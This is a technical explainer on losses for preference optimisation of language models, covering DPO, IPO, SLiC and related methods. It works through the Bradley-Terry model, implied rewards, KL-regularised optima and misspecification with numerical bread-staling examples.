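# Objectives for preference optimisation of language models from paired and unpaired feedback

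## Feedback data, likelihood ratios and implied reward

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model according to judgements of its answers, made by people or by another model. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. A loss, or objective, is the formula that converts these judgements into a number that training reduces.

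Since 2023, researchers have published a family of losses that are computed directly from the model's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and binary classifier optimisation (BCO) need only one answer, labelled good or bad. All three are based on how much more likely the model is to give an answer now than before this stage of training.

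### Three records for one prompt

Take the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and two answers to it. Answer A reads: "Its starch recrystallises, which firms the crumb. A fridge speeds this up." Answer B reads: "Bread goes stale because the water in it evaporates into the air, so the best thing is to keep the loaf in the fridge." A is right, and B gives advice that makes the bread worse. A developer might hold any of these records about them:

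| Kind of record | What it contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Prompt, answer A, answer B | A is better than B |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Prompt, answer B | Thumbs-down |
| Rating | Prompt, answer A | 4 out of 5 |

Comparisons are paired feedback, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are unpaired, or binary, feedback. A comparison records only the order of two answers, so it looks the same whether the rater thought both were good or both were poor. A thumbs-down puts an answer below some standard but does not rank it against other answers with the same label. A rating gives both an order and a level if different people use the scale in the same way, which is a strong assumption. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute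 number, so raters picked the best of four answers instead. The basic forms of DPO, KTO and BCO do not take 1 to 5 ratings directly, so the developer first has to split the scale at a threshold or pair up rated answers.

One labelling job can yield feedback in several formats. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers also collected quality scores from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no flags for faults such as failing to follow the instruction. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but these overlap heavily, so they provide less information than 36 comparisons from different prompts. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass, so they instead kept all the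 comparisons from a prompt together in one batch element.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes binary feedback as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. The paper offers this as motivation and does not measure it, but it is easy to believe for a product whose users click thumbs up or down in passing and would seldom read two answers to compare them.

Neither format guarantees useful content. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model can learn coarse habits of formatting or refusal from the data, but not subtle truthfulness. The format also doesn't show whether the judge was a person or an AI, because the records look the same. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the bias from an AI judge as any gap between its preference probabilities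 and the human ones. A loss that receives only the labels cannot correct for this bias.

### Policy, reference model and log-ratio

The policy is the language model being trained. It gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y|x), where θ denotes the weights that training changes. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy at the start of training, usually a supervised fine-tuned model.

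A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which soon becomes minute, so practitioners work with logarithms and the product becomes a sum:

log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(y₁|x) + log π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) + …

The sum covers only the answer's tokens, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

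The log-ratio is log π_θ(y|x) minus log π_ref(y|x). At the first step of training the policy and the reference are normally the same model, so every log-ratio is zero. Suppose that some way into training the two bread answers stand as follows, with A at 20 tokens and B at 30:

| | A (preferred) | B (dispreferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 30 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −40 | −42 |
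| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −45 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −3 |

A log-probability of −40 is a chance of about four in a billion billion, which is ordinary for one exact wording. The log-ratios mean that the policy makes A about 7.4 times as likely as the reference does (e² ≈ 7.4) and B about a twentieth as likely (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The average shift per token is 0.1 nats up for A and 0.1 nats down for B, so B's total shift is larger only because B is longer.

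### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from a comparison, a method needs some account of how comparisons come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

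The sigmoid function σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5. A difference of 0.5 gives 0.62, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Equivalently, the reward difference is the log odds that A wins.

These probabilities allow for disagreement between raters, which occurs in real feedback data. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally hard and raters chose independently, this rate would imply that each rater had an 84 per cent chance of choosing the better answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6.

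The model is also restrictive. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, it requires A to beat C 88 per cent of the time, but real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern. Zhao lists fatigue, differences in expertise and disagreement over values among the factors that a single reward cannot separate, and treats the model as a convenient approximation, justified by the simple loss it gives.

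Until 2023 the standard way to use such a model had two steps, together known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. They then had the policy write new answers, scored them with the reward model and updated the policy by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The method works, and it produced InstructGPT, but several things can go wrong. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a poor reward model can spoil the policy that learns from it. Good reward models are hard to train, and OpenAI's team kept theirs to 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. The reinforcement-learning step is slow, mainly because the policy must generate text throughout, and according to Ethayarajh and colleagues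 it is often unstable. Researchers developed the direct losses to remove both steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer could pursue the same goal with an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. The drawback is that the policy no longer gets scores on its own new answers unless someone collects more feedback.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

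The goal in question is to earn reward without straying far from the reference model. For each prompt, reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is simply the average log-ratio over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Implementations of RLHF commonly charge the penalty token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token.

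Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable and to preserve some variety in the output. In their experiments on style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because the raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid.

The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues is short. Inside the average, each answer contributes r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which equals the log of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). That denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum, and divide by it:

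π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards 0.2 and 0, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the weights exp(r/β) are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so Z = 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 4.19, and the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.88 and the worse one 0.12. With β = 1, the better answer would get only 0.55, because a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. A very small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward answer.

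The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the reference gives every answer nonzero probability. A real network with finite training only approaches π*. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the form of the optimum to evaluate PPO on a task with a known reward. A significant gap remained after two million training episodes, but longer training largely closed it.

### Implied reward and the term nobody can compute

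Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the two-answer case, the better answer's reward of 0.2 splits into 0.057 from the log-ratio and 0.143 from Z(x). The worse answer's reward of 0 splits into −0.143 from the log-ratio and 0.143 from Z(x). The second term is the same for both because Z(x) is a sum over all answers. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward function and β.

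No one can compute that sum for a real language model. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. One could instead estimate Z by sampling answers from the reference model and averaging exp(r/β), but rare, excellent answers dominate the average. If β is 0.1 and one answer in 10,000 has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0, the rare answer has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 and the true Z is about 3.2. Yet nine times in ten, a sample of 1,000 answers would miss the rare answer and give an estimate of 1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies this right tail as the main difficulty and avoids it by transforming the rewards so that Z becomes tractable. This requires a numerical reward for each answer, which developers don't have if their only feedback is thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings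 or comparisons.

The missing term, β log Z(x), does not always matter. Adding 5 to both rewards in the two-answer case would multiply both weights, and therefore Z, by e⁵⁰, leaving π* unchanged. Bradley-Terry probabilities would not change either, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. A loss for pairs can therefore subtract one answer's reward from the other's to cancel β log Z(x), as DPO does. With a single answer there is no second reward to subtract, so KTO and BCO must each supply a reference point, a level above which an answer's reward counts as good.

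What remains without the term is the implied reward:

r_θ(x, y) = β (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

Computing the implied reward r_θ requires only the log-probabilities of one answer under the policy and the reference model. Substituting r_θ into the formula for Z(x) cancels the reference probabilities and leaves the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1. The current policy is therefore always the exact optimum for its own implied reward, even when training is going badly. A positive reward means that the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, but it doesn't show that the answer is better.

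Rafailov and colleagues include β in the implied reward, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out of r_θ in the KTO loss and multiply by it afterwards. With β = 0.1, the rewards in two training logs may therefore differ tenfold only because they are defined differently.

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses a default β of 0.1, and 0.5 for one summarisation task. With β at 0.1, the bread answers have implied rewards of +0.2 for A and −0.3 for B. The difference between these rewards, called the margin, is 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin gives a 62 per cent chance that A is preferred to B.

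## Training on paired comparisons with DPO

In the bread example, the policy's implied rewards give answer A a 62 per cent chance of beating answer B, and the rater chose A. DPO changes the policy's weights to make recorded choices like this one more probable. It follows the same procedure as fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, except that the implied reward replaces the reward model's score.

### Deriving the loss

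Call the preferred answer y_w and the dispreferred one y_l, for winner and loser. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of the recorded verdict is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward in this formula with its inverted form, β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, which leaves:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

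Nobody knows the optimal policy π*, but the formula gives a way to look for it: put the trainable policy π_θ in its place and choose the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over its records, so it is easier to minimise the average negative logarithm:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(m)], where m = r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)

Here m is the margin. The bread pair's margin of 0.5 gives a loss of −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the first step every margin is zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. An implementation whose initial loss is far from this value probably has a bug, such as a reference model loaded from the wrong checkpoint.

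The same cancellation works for rankings. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer in the full set, then of the best remaining answer, and so on. Each choice is among answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels each time. A developer with rankings of nine answers can use this version of the loss without breaking each ranking into 36 overlapping pairs.

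In each training step, the policy and the reference model both score the two answers, and neither generates text. Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and gradually raised the learning rate to 1e-6 over the first 150 steps.

### The gradient

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(−m) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

Gradient descent pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the dispreferred answer's down with equal weight. This weight, σ(−m), is the probability of the opposite verdict under the implied rewards. For the bread pair, it is σ(−0.5) = 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start of training. The sign inside σ is wrong in the appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper but correct in the main text.

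| Margin | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 nats | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so training concentrates on pairs with small or negative margins. Some of those will be hard cases and others will be labelling mistakes, but the weight does not depend on which.

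Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the dispreferred one, and found that it could make the model degenerate. This is unsurprising, because a log-probability has no lower limit and nothing in that version stops the optimiser from lowering the dispreferred answer's indefinitely.

The DPO loss is reduced by raising the preferred answer's log-probability and by lowering the dispreferred answer's, but both log-probabilities depend on the same weights. A training step can therefore lower both and still reduce the loss, provided that the dispreferred answer's log-probability falls by more.

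### What the loss identifies

Suppose that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability p, and that the dataset contains many independent verdicts on this pair. If m is now the implied reward of a minus that of b, the average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p. The optimal margin is therefore the log odds of a winning:

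m* = logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.75 this margin is log 3, or 1.10. With three verdicts for a and one for b, each verdict for a pushes the margin up with weight 0.25 and the verdict for b pushes it down with weight 0.75, so the pushes cancel. The average loss at that point is 0.562. If raters really do split three to one, a training loss well below 0.562 means that the policy is memorising individual verdicts.

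β does not appear in the optimal margin. It determines how far the policy must move to produce that margin, since the log-ratio difference is logit(p)/β. At p = 0.75 this comes to 11 nats with β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats with β = 0.5. Eleven nats is a large shift: it multiplies the odds of a against b by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. So a preference held by three raters in four becomes near-certainty between the two answers, unless the reference model strongly favoured the other one. DPO did not introduce this exaggeration. The KL-regularised objective prescribes the same shift for a reward difference of 1.10 when β is 0.1.

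Comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward, because they cannot reveal a term f(x) that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ only by such a term into one class. They prove that each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The probabilities in π must sum to one, which fixes f(x). In the earlier case of two possible answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0, DPO would find the equivalent rewards 0.057 and −0.143.

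This uniqueness requires comparisons that link all the possible answers. A real dataset contains perhaps two of the vast number of possible answers to a prompt. If the policy's log-probabilities for the bread answers both fell by 10 nats, to −48 and −55, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. Their lost probability would go to answers that nobody has judged. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and traces it to an oversimplified regulariser in the loss.

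### When DPO matches the reward-model route

DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters, the comparisons cover the relevant answers, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and the deviations affect the two methods differently.

If Bradley-Terry is wrong, the two routes can still agree with each other because they fit the same wrong model to the same data, but that model can misrepresent the raters' preferences. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by nine to one. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives every answer the same reward, and the policy stays at the reference. If the developer collected only A against B and B against C, the best fit would give A a reward 4.4 higher than C's, although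 nine raters in ten would choose C. The result therefore depends on which answers the developer compares. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) includes the sampling distribution in its account of the optimum, both for DPO and for a related loss, IPO.

Coverage matters because RLHF and DPO measure distance from the reference model on different answers. RLHF's KL penalty is computed on the policy's own answers, so it penalises drift towards strange text as soon as the policy produces any. DPO computes log-ratios only for answers in the dataset. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a counterexample by Song and colleagues (2024) in which a policy's implied reward is close to the true one, but the policy is far from the reference. It is unclear whether DPO would ever reach that policy.

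Song and colleagues argued that DPO needs a limit, C, on how many times more probable any policy in the class can make an answer than the reference does. The bread answer A has a log-probability of −40 under the reference, so if the class includes a policy that always gives this answer, C must be at least e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A guarantee with a constant that large has little practical value. A simpler precaution is to compare answers that the reference model wrote. When the answers came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference on the preferred ones so that it gives them reasonable probabilities.

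The remaining condition, a rich enough policy class, has received the most attention since 2025. The derivation assumes that training can set every answer's probability independently. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others too. Gopalan and colleagues show that, given unlimited data, DPO selects the implied reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, among those the policy can express. It measures closeness by KL divergence and weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset. These frequencies can determine which reward DPO selects, but only if the policy cannot express the true reward.

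Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore favour the first answer only at the second's expense. The margin between the first and third answers is βθ, and their true reward difference is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between those two, DPO sets θ close to 1/β. The paper's proof uses a large β, but β = 1 makes the effect easier to see:

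| | First answer (reward 2) | Second answer (reward 3) | Third answer (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best policy in the class for the KL-regularised objective | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO lowers the probability of the best answer and ends with a lower average reward than the reference model. This happens because some pairs are compared more often than others. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ would be about −0.43 and the best answer would become more likely. Noise and poor optimisation can't explain the result, since the example assumes unlimited comparisons generated by the Bradley-Terry model and an exact minimum of the loss. Coverage can't explain it either, since it is as good as possible, with C = 3.

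The example proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how common the failure is in networks with billions of weights, which are much more flexible than a policy with one. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a modified loss, AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable correction to each answer's implied reward, restricted to changes that would not alter the best policy near the reference model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and to 39.3 with AuxDPO. The gap is consistent with misspecification substantially reducing DPO's accuracy, although the extra variables might also help by making the policy fit individual verdicts less tightly.

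A separate reward model is not automatically better, because it can fall short as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out who wins in each case, using the KL-regularised objective under the true reward as the score:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
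| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Equal if both can express the same reward differences; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. Online DPO, which uses judgments of new answers from the current policy, does not necessarily match RLHF in this case. When only the reward model is limited, DPO benefits from not having one. Shi and colleagues tested these predictions using online DPO on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. Because these were small experiments on one safety dataset, they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

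Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the usual bottleneck. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a policy has to get every next-token probability right. For example, the correct probability of "in" after "Keep the loaf" depends on the rewards of all the endings that might follow and on how likely the reference model is to write them.

Learning this more complicated target can also take more data. In a two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the researchers show that a reward model's squared error can scale as (k log d)/n for n comparisons, while DPO's scales as d/n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000, ignoring unspecified constants. The advantage comes from an estimator designed for sparse rewards, so it does not apply to every reward model. Still, in tests with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, an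 ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implied reward when data was scarce.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the further condition that the optimal policy must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This can fail when the reference model strongly favours the dispreferred answer. Suppose that the reference makes the dispreferred answer 5 nats more likely, that the reward difference is 0.2 and that β is 0.1. The optimum moves the gap by 0.2/0.1 = 2 nats, which leaves the dispreferred answer 3 nats ahead, or about 20 times as likely. DPO's loss still falls throughout training, and its margin, which is measured relative to the reference, ends up positive.

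RLHF's optimum has the same 3-nat gap, and DPO reaches it if the other conditions hold, so Yang and colleagues' equations do not support their conclusion that the two methods optimise different objectives in this case. The weight on DPO's gradient at the first step is 0.5 whatever probabilities the reference model assigns to the pair, because the weight depends only on how the policy has changed since then. This counts against their argument that a poor reference weakens the gradient. Their example is better read as a warning about the objective both methods share and about a common training metric, the proportion of pairs with a positive margin. This metric measures how often the policy has moved in the right direction, and it can approach 100 per cent while the policy still gives many dispreferred answers the higher probability.

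### Unanimous preferences

The optimal margin grows without limit as raters approach full agreement:

| Probability that a beats b | Optimal margin | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11 nats | 2.2 nats |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22 nats | 4.4 nats |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 69 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 | None (infinite) | None (infinite) | None (infinite) |

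At p = 1 the average loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling towards zero as m grows, so no finite m minimises it. β then has no effect on the limiting policy, because an infinite margin divided by 0.1 or by 10 is still infinite, and the policy never produces the losing answer. Under the KL-regularised objective with a finite reward, β would still matter. In the earlier two-answer case, where the reward difference was 0.2, a β of 1 left the worse answer with a probability of 0.45.

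Azar and colleagues analysed this problem in 2023 using a more general objective, which is described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The objective maximises the average of a function Ψ of the win probability, minus the usual KL penalty. DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which is infinite at q = 1, so no finite penalty can offset it. Their alternative, IPO, uses the win probability itself, which never exceeds 1. In a synthetic test with a few possible actions, DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO avoided.

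Human raters are rarely unanimous. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. But if a dataset has only one verdict per pair, the preferred response in every pair has an observed win rate of 100 per cent, even if a second rater would have chosen the other. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO-style methods for treating labels as deterministic even when the datasets come from people whose judgements vary. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes deterministic preferences as the usual case.

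Having several comparisons per prompt does not help if they are all consistent. If some set of implied rewards puts every recorded pair in the right order, each doubling of those rewards doubles every margin and lowers the loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proves a result of this kind for reward models trained on graded judgements, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and notes that it also applies to DPO.

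In practice the margin grows slowly because the gradient weight fades. Once the loss on a pair is small, reducing it by a further factor of e (about 2.7) takes one more unit of margin, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Training therefore ends at a finite margin that depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so these settings partly determine what β was meant to control. A reward model trained on the same verdicts also has unbounded optimal scores, but RLHF weighs the finite scores the model learns against the KL penalty in a separate step, so β keeps its effect there.

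The margin can grow without the preferred answer becoming more likely. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinite size, often in policies that give almost no probability even to the preferred answers.

Conflicting verdicts limit the margin between answers. For the answers to one prompt, a finite optimum exists if, however one divides them into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other. For a single pair, this means at least one verdict in each direction. A dataset with one verdict per pair cannot meet this condition for any single pair, so it depends on the model's shared weights, through which a verdict on one prompt can limit the margin on a similar one. A developer who has four votes on a pair, split three to one, should keep all four as separate records, because they give an optimal margin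 of 1.10, whereas the majority verdict alone gives no finite optimum.

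## Choosing another loss for pairs

DPO's loss has no finite optimal margin for a pair that has been judged only once. IPO and SLiC change the shape of the loss so that training stops widening the margin, or starts to narrow it, once it is large enough. SimPO and ORPO instead change the reward, scoring an answer by its average log-probability per token, and need no reference model.

### IPO's fixed target

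Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived identity preference optimisation (IPO) without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The quantity to maximise is the policy's average win rate, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. An answer's average win rate, w(y), is the probability that raters prefer it to another answer drawn at random for the same prompt. It takes the place of the reward in the KL-regularised objective, and τ takes the place of β, so the optimum has the same form as before:

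π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(w(y)/τ) / Z(x)

Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z(x). The optimal log-ratio difference between answers a and b is therefore (w(a) − w(b))/τ. Suppose that a and b are the only answers, that a beats b with probability p, and that the random opponent is equally likely to be either. An answer has an even chance against itself, so w(a) = 0.25 + p/2 and w(b) = 0.75 − p/2. With h for the log-ratio difference, the optimum is

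h* = (2p − 1)/(2τ)

Nobody has to estimate the win rates to train towards this. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss on individual verdicts has the same minimum:

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²]

Here h is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the dispreferred answer's. If raters choose a with probability p, the average loss is p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))², which is lowest at the h* above. With τ and β both at 0.1, the optimal log-ratio differences are:

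| Probability that a beats b | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 0.9 | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 0.99 | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 1 | None (infinite) | 5 nats |

The bread answers have log-ratios of +2 and −3, so h is 5 nats, which is IPO's target for a single verdict. IPO would leave h at 5 and lower it if it rose higher. DPO would keep raising h, with a weight of 0.378.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy dataset that contained each pairing of three answers once, ranked in a consistent order. DPO overfitted at every τ, but IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

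Another of their examples, with four answers, is less convincing. The first answer beats the second 99 per cent of the time but loses to each of the others 75 per cent of the time, while the fourth beats every rival 75 per cent of the time. They report that IPO picks the fourth answer at τ = 0.1 and DPO picks the first. But if all pairings are equally common, the exact minimum of DPO's loss also favours the fourth, because a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced comparisons ranks answers by average win rate, just as IPO does. DPO's loss separates the fourth answer from the first by about 8.5 nats, compared with about 1.9 for IPO. DPO's reported choice of the first answer probably comes from some other feature of the experiment, such as uneven sampling.

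IPO keeps the reference model but, like DPO, leaves the likelihoods of individual answers underdetermined, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Its fixed target also limits how far training can correct the reference model's rankings. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference favoured the dispreferred answer by more than 1/(2τ) nats. At τ = 0.1 this threshold is 5 nats, so if the reference favoured the dispreferred answer by 8 nats, the policy still favours it by 3.

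In principle, IPO suits data where each pair has only one verdict or the raters nearly all agree, because β loses its effect on DPO's optimum in those cases.

### DPO, IPO and the hinge as one family

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), write many pairwise losses as the average of a convex function f of the margin m. The function must slope downwards at m = 0, so that training starts by favouring the preferred answer. DPO uses a logistic curve, IPO a squared one, and SLiC a hinge, which falls in a straight line to zero and then stays flat. Minimising the average loss for a pair with preference probability p gives these optimal margins:

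| Loss | f(m) | p = 0.75 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 1.10 | 4.60 | Infinite |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss discards the strength of a preference, because a 51 per cent majority produces the same optimal margin as a 99 per cent one. With IPO, the optimal margin still increases with the size of the majority, but over a compressed range.

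In this notation, IPO's target is a margin of 1, or 1/β nats. Azar and colleagues write the same target as 1/(2τ) nats, so GPO's β is twice their τ. A developer who copies a τ of 0.1 into code that uses GPO's β will get a target of 10 nats instead of 5.

GPO applies f to the policy's margin, whereas Azar and colleagues' general objective, ΨPO, applies a function Ψ to the raters' probabilities. The names are easy to confuse because *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses ΨPO for a convex function of the margin.

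Near the start of training, margins are small and every smooth loss in the family is close to a parabola. In that region DPO regularises about half as strongly as the squared loss, so it needs twice the β for the same effect. The losses differ more at large margins, where DPO's logistic loss still favours a larger margin but with a shrinking gradient, the hinge loss has zero gradient, and the squared loss favours a smaller margin.

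In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the choice of β mattered more than the shape of the loss. They trained summarisation models with six losses at many values of β and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The losses reached similar best win rates, at similar distances from the reference model. Win rates peaked at a β of about 1 for the squared losses and about 10 for most of the others. The choice of β also mattered more than the shape in a further test with a different judge. Comparing two losses at one shared value of β is therefore a poor way to choose between them.

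### SLiC's hinge and language-modelling term

The original SLiC loss differs from the hinge in the GPO family because it has no reference model. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge to plain log-probabilities and add a language-modelling term:

L_SLiC = max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_t|x)

The answer y_t is a good text for the model to imitate, either human-written or the best of several samples from the model. With δ = 1, the value in the paper's experiments, the hinge term is already zero for the bread pair at the first step, because the starting model favours A by 2 nats. In GPO's version, every pair starts at a margin of zero and, with β = 0.1, the loss keeps increasing the log-ratio difference until it reaches 10 nats.

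SLiC does not use a reference model, which saves the memory needed for a second copy. Instead, a language-modelling term keeps the policy close to the target texts. This also keeps it close to the starting model only if the target texts resemble that model's outputs. SLiC therefore suits developers who have good example answers as well as comparisons.

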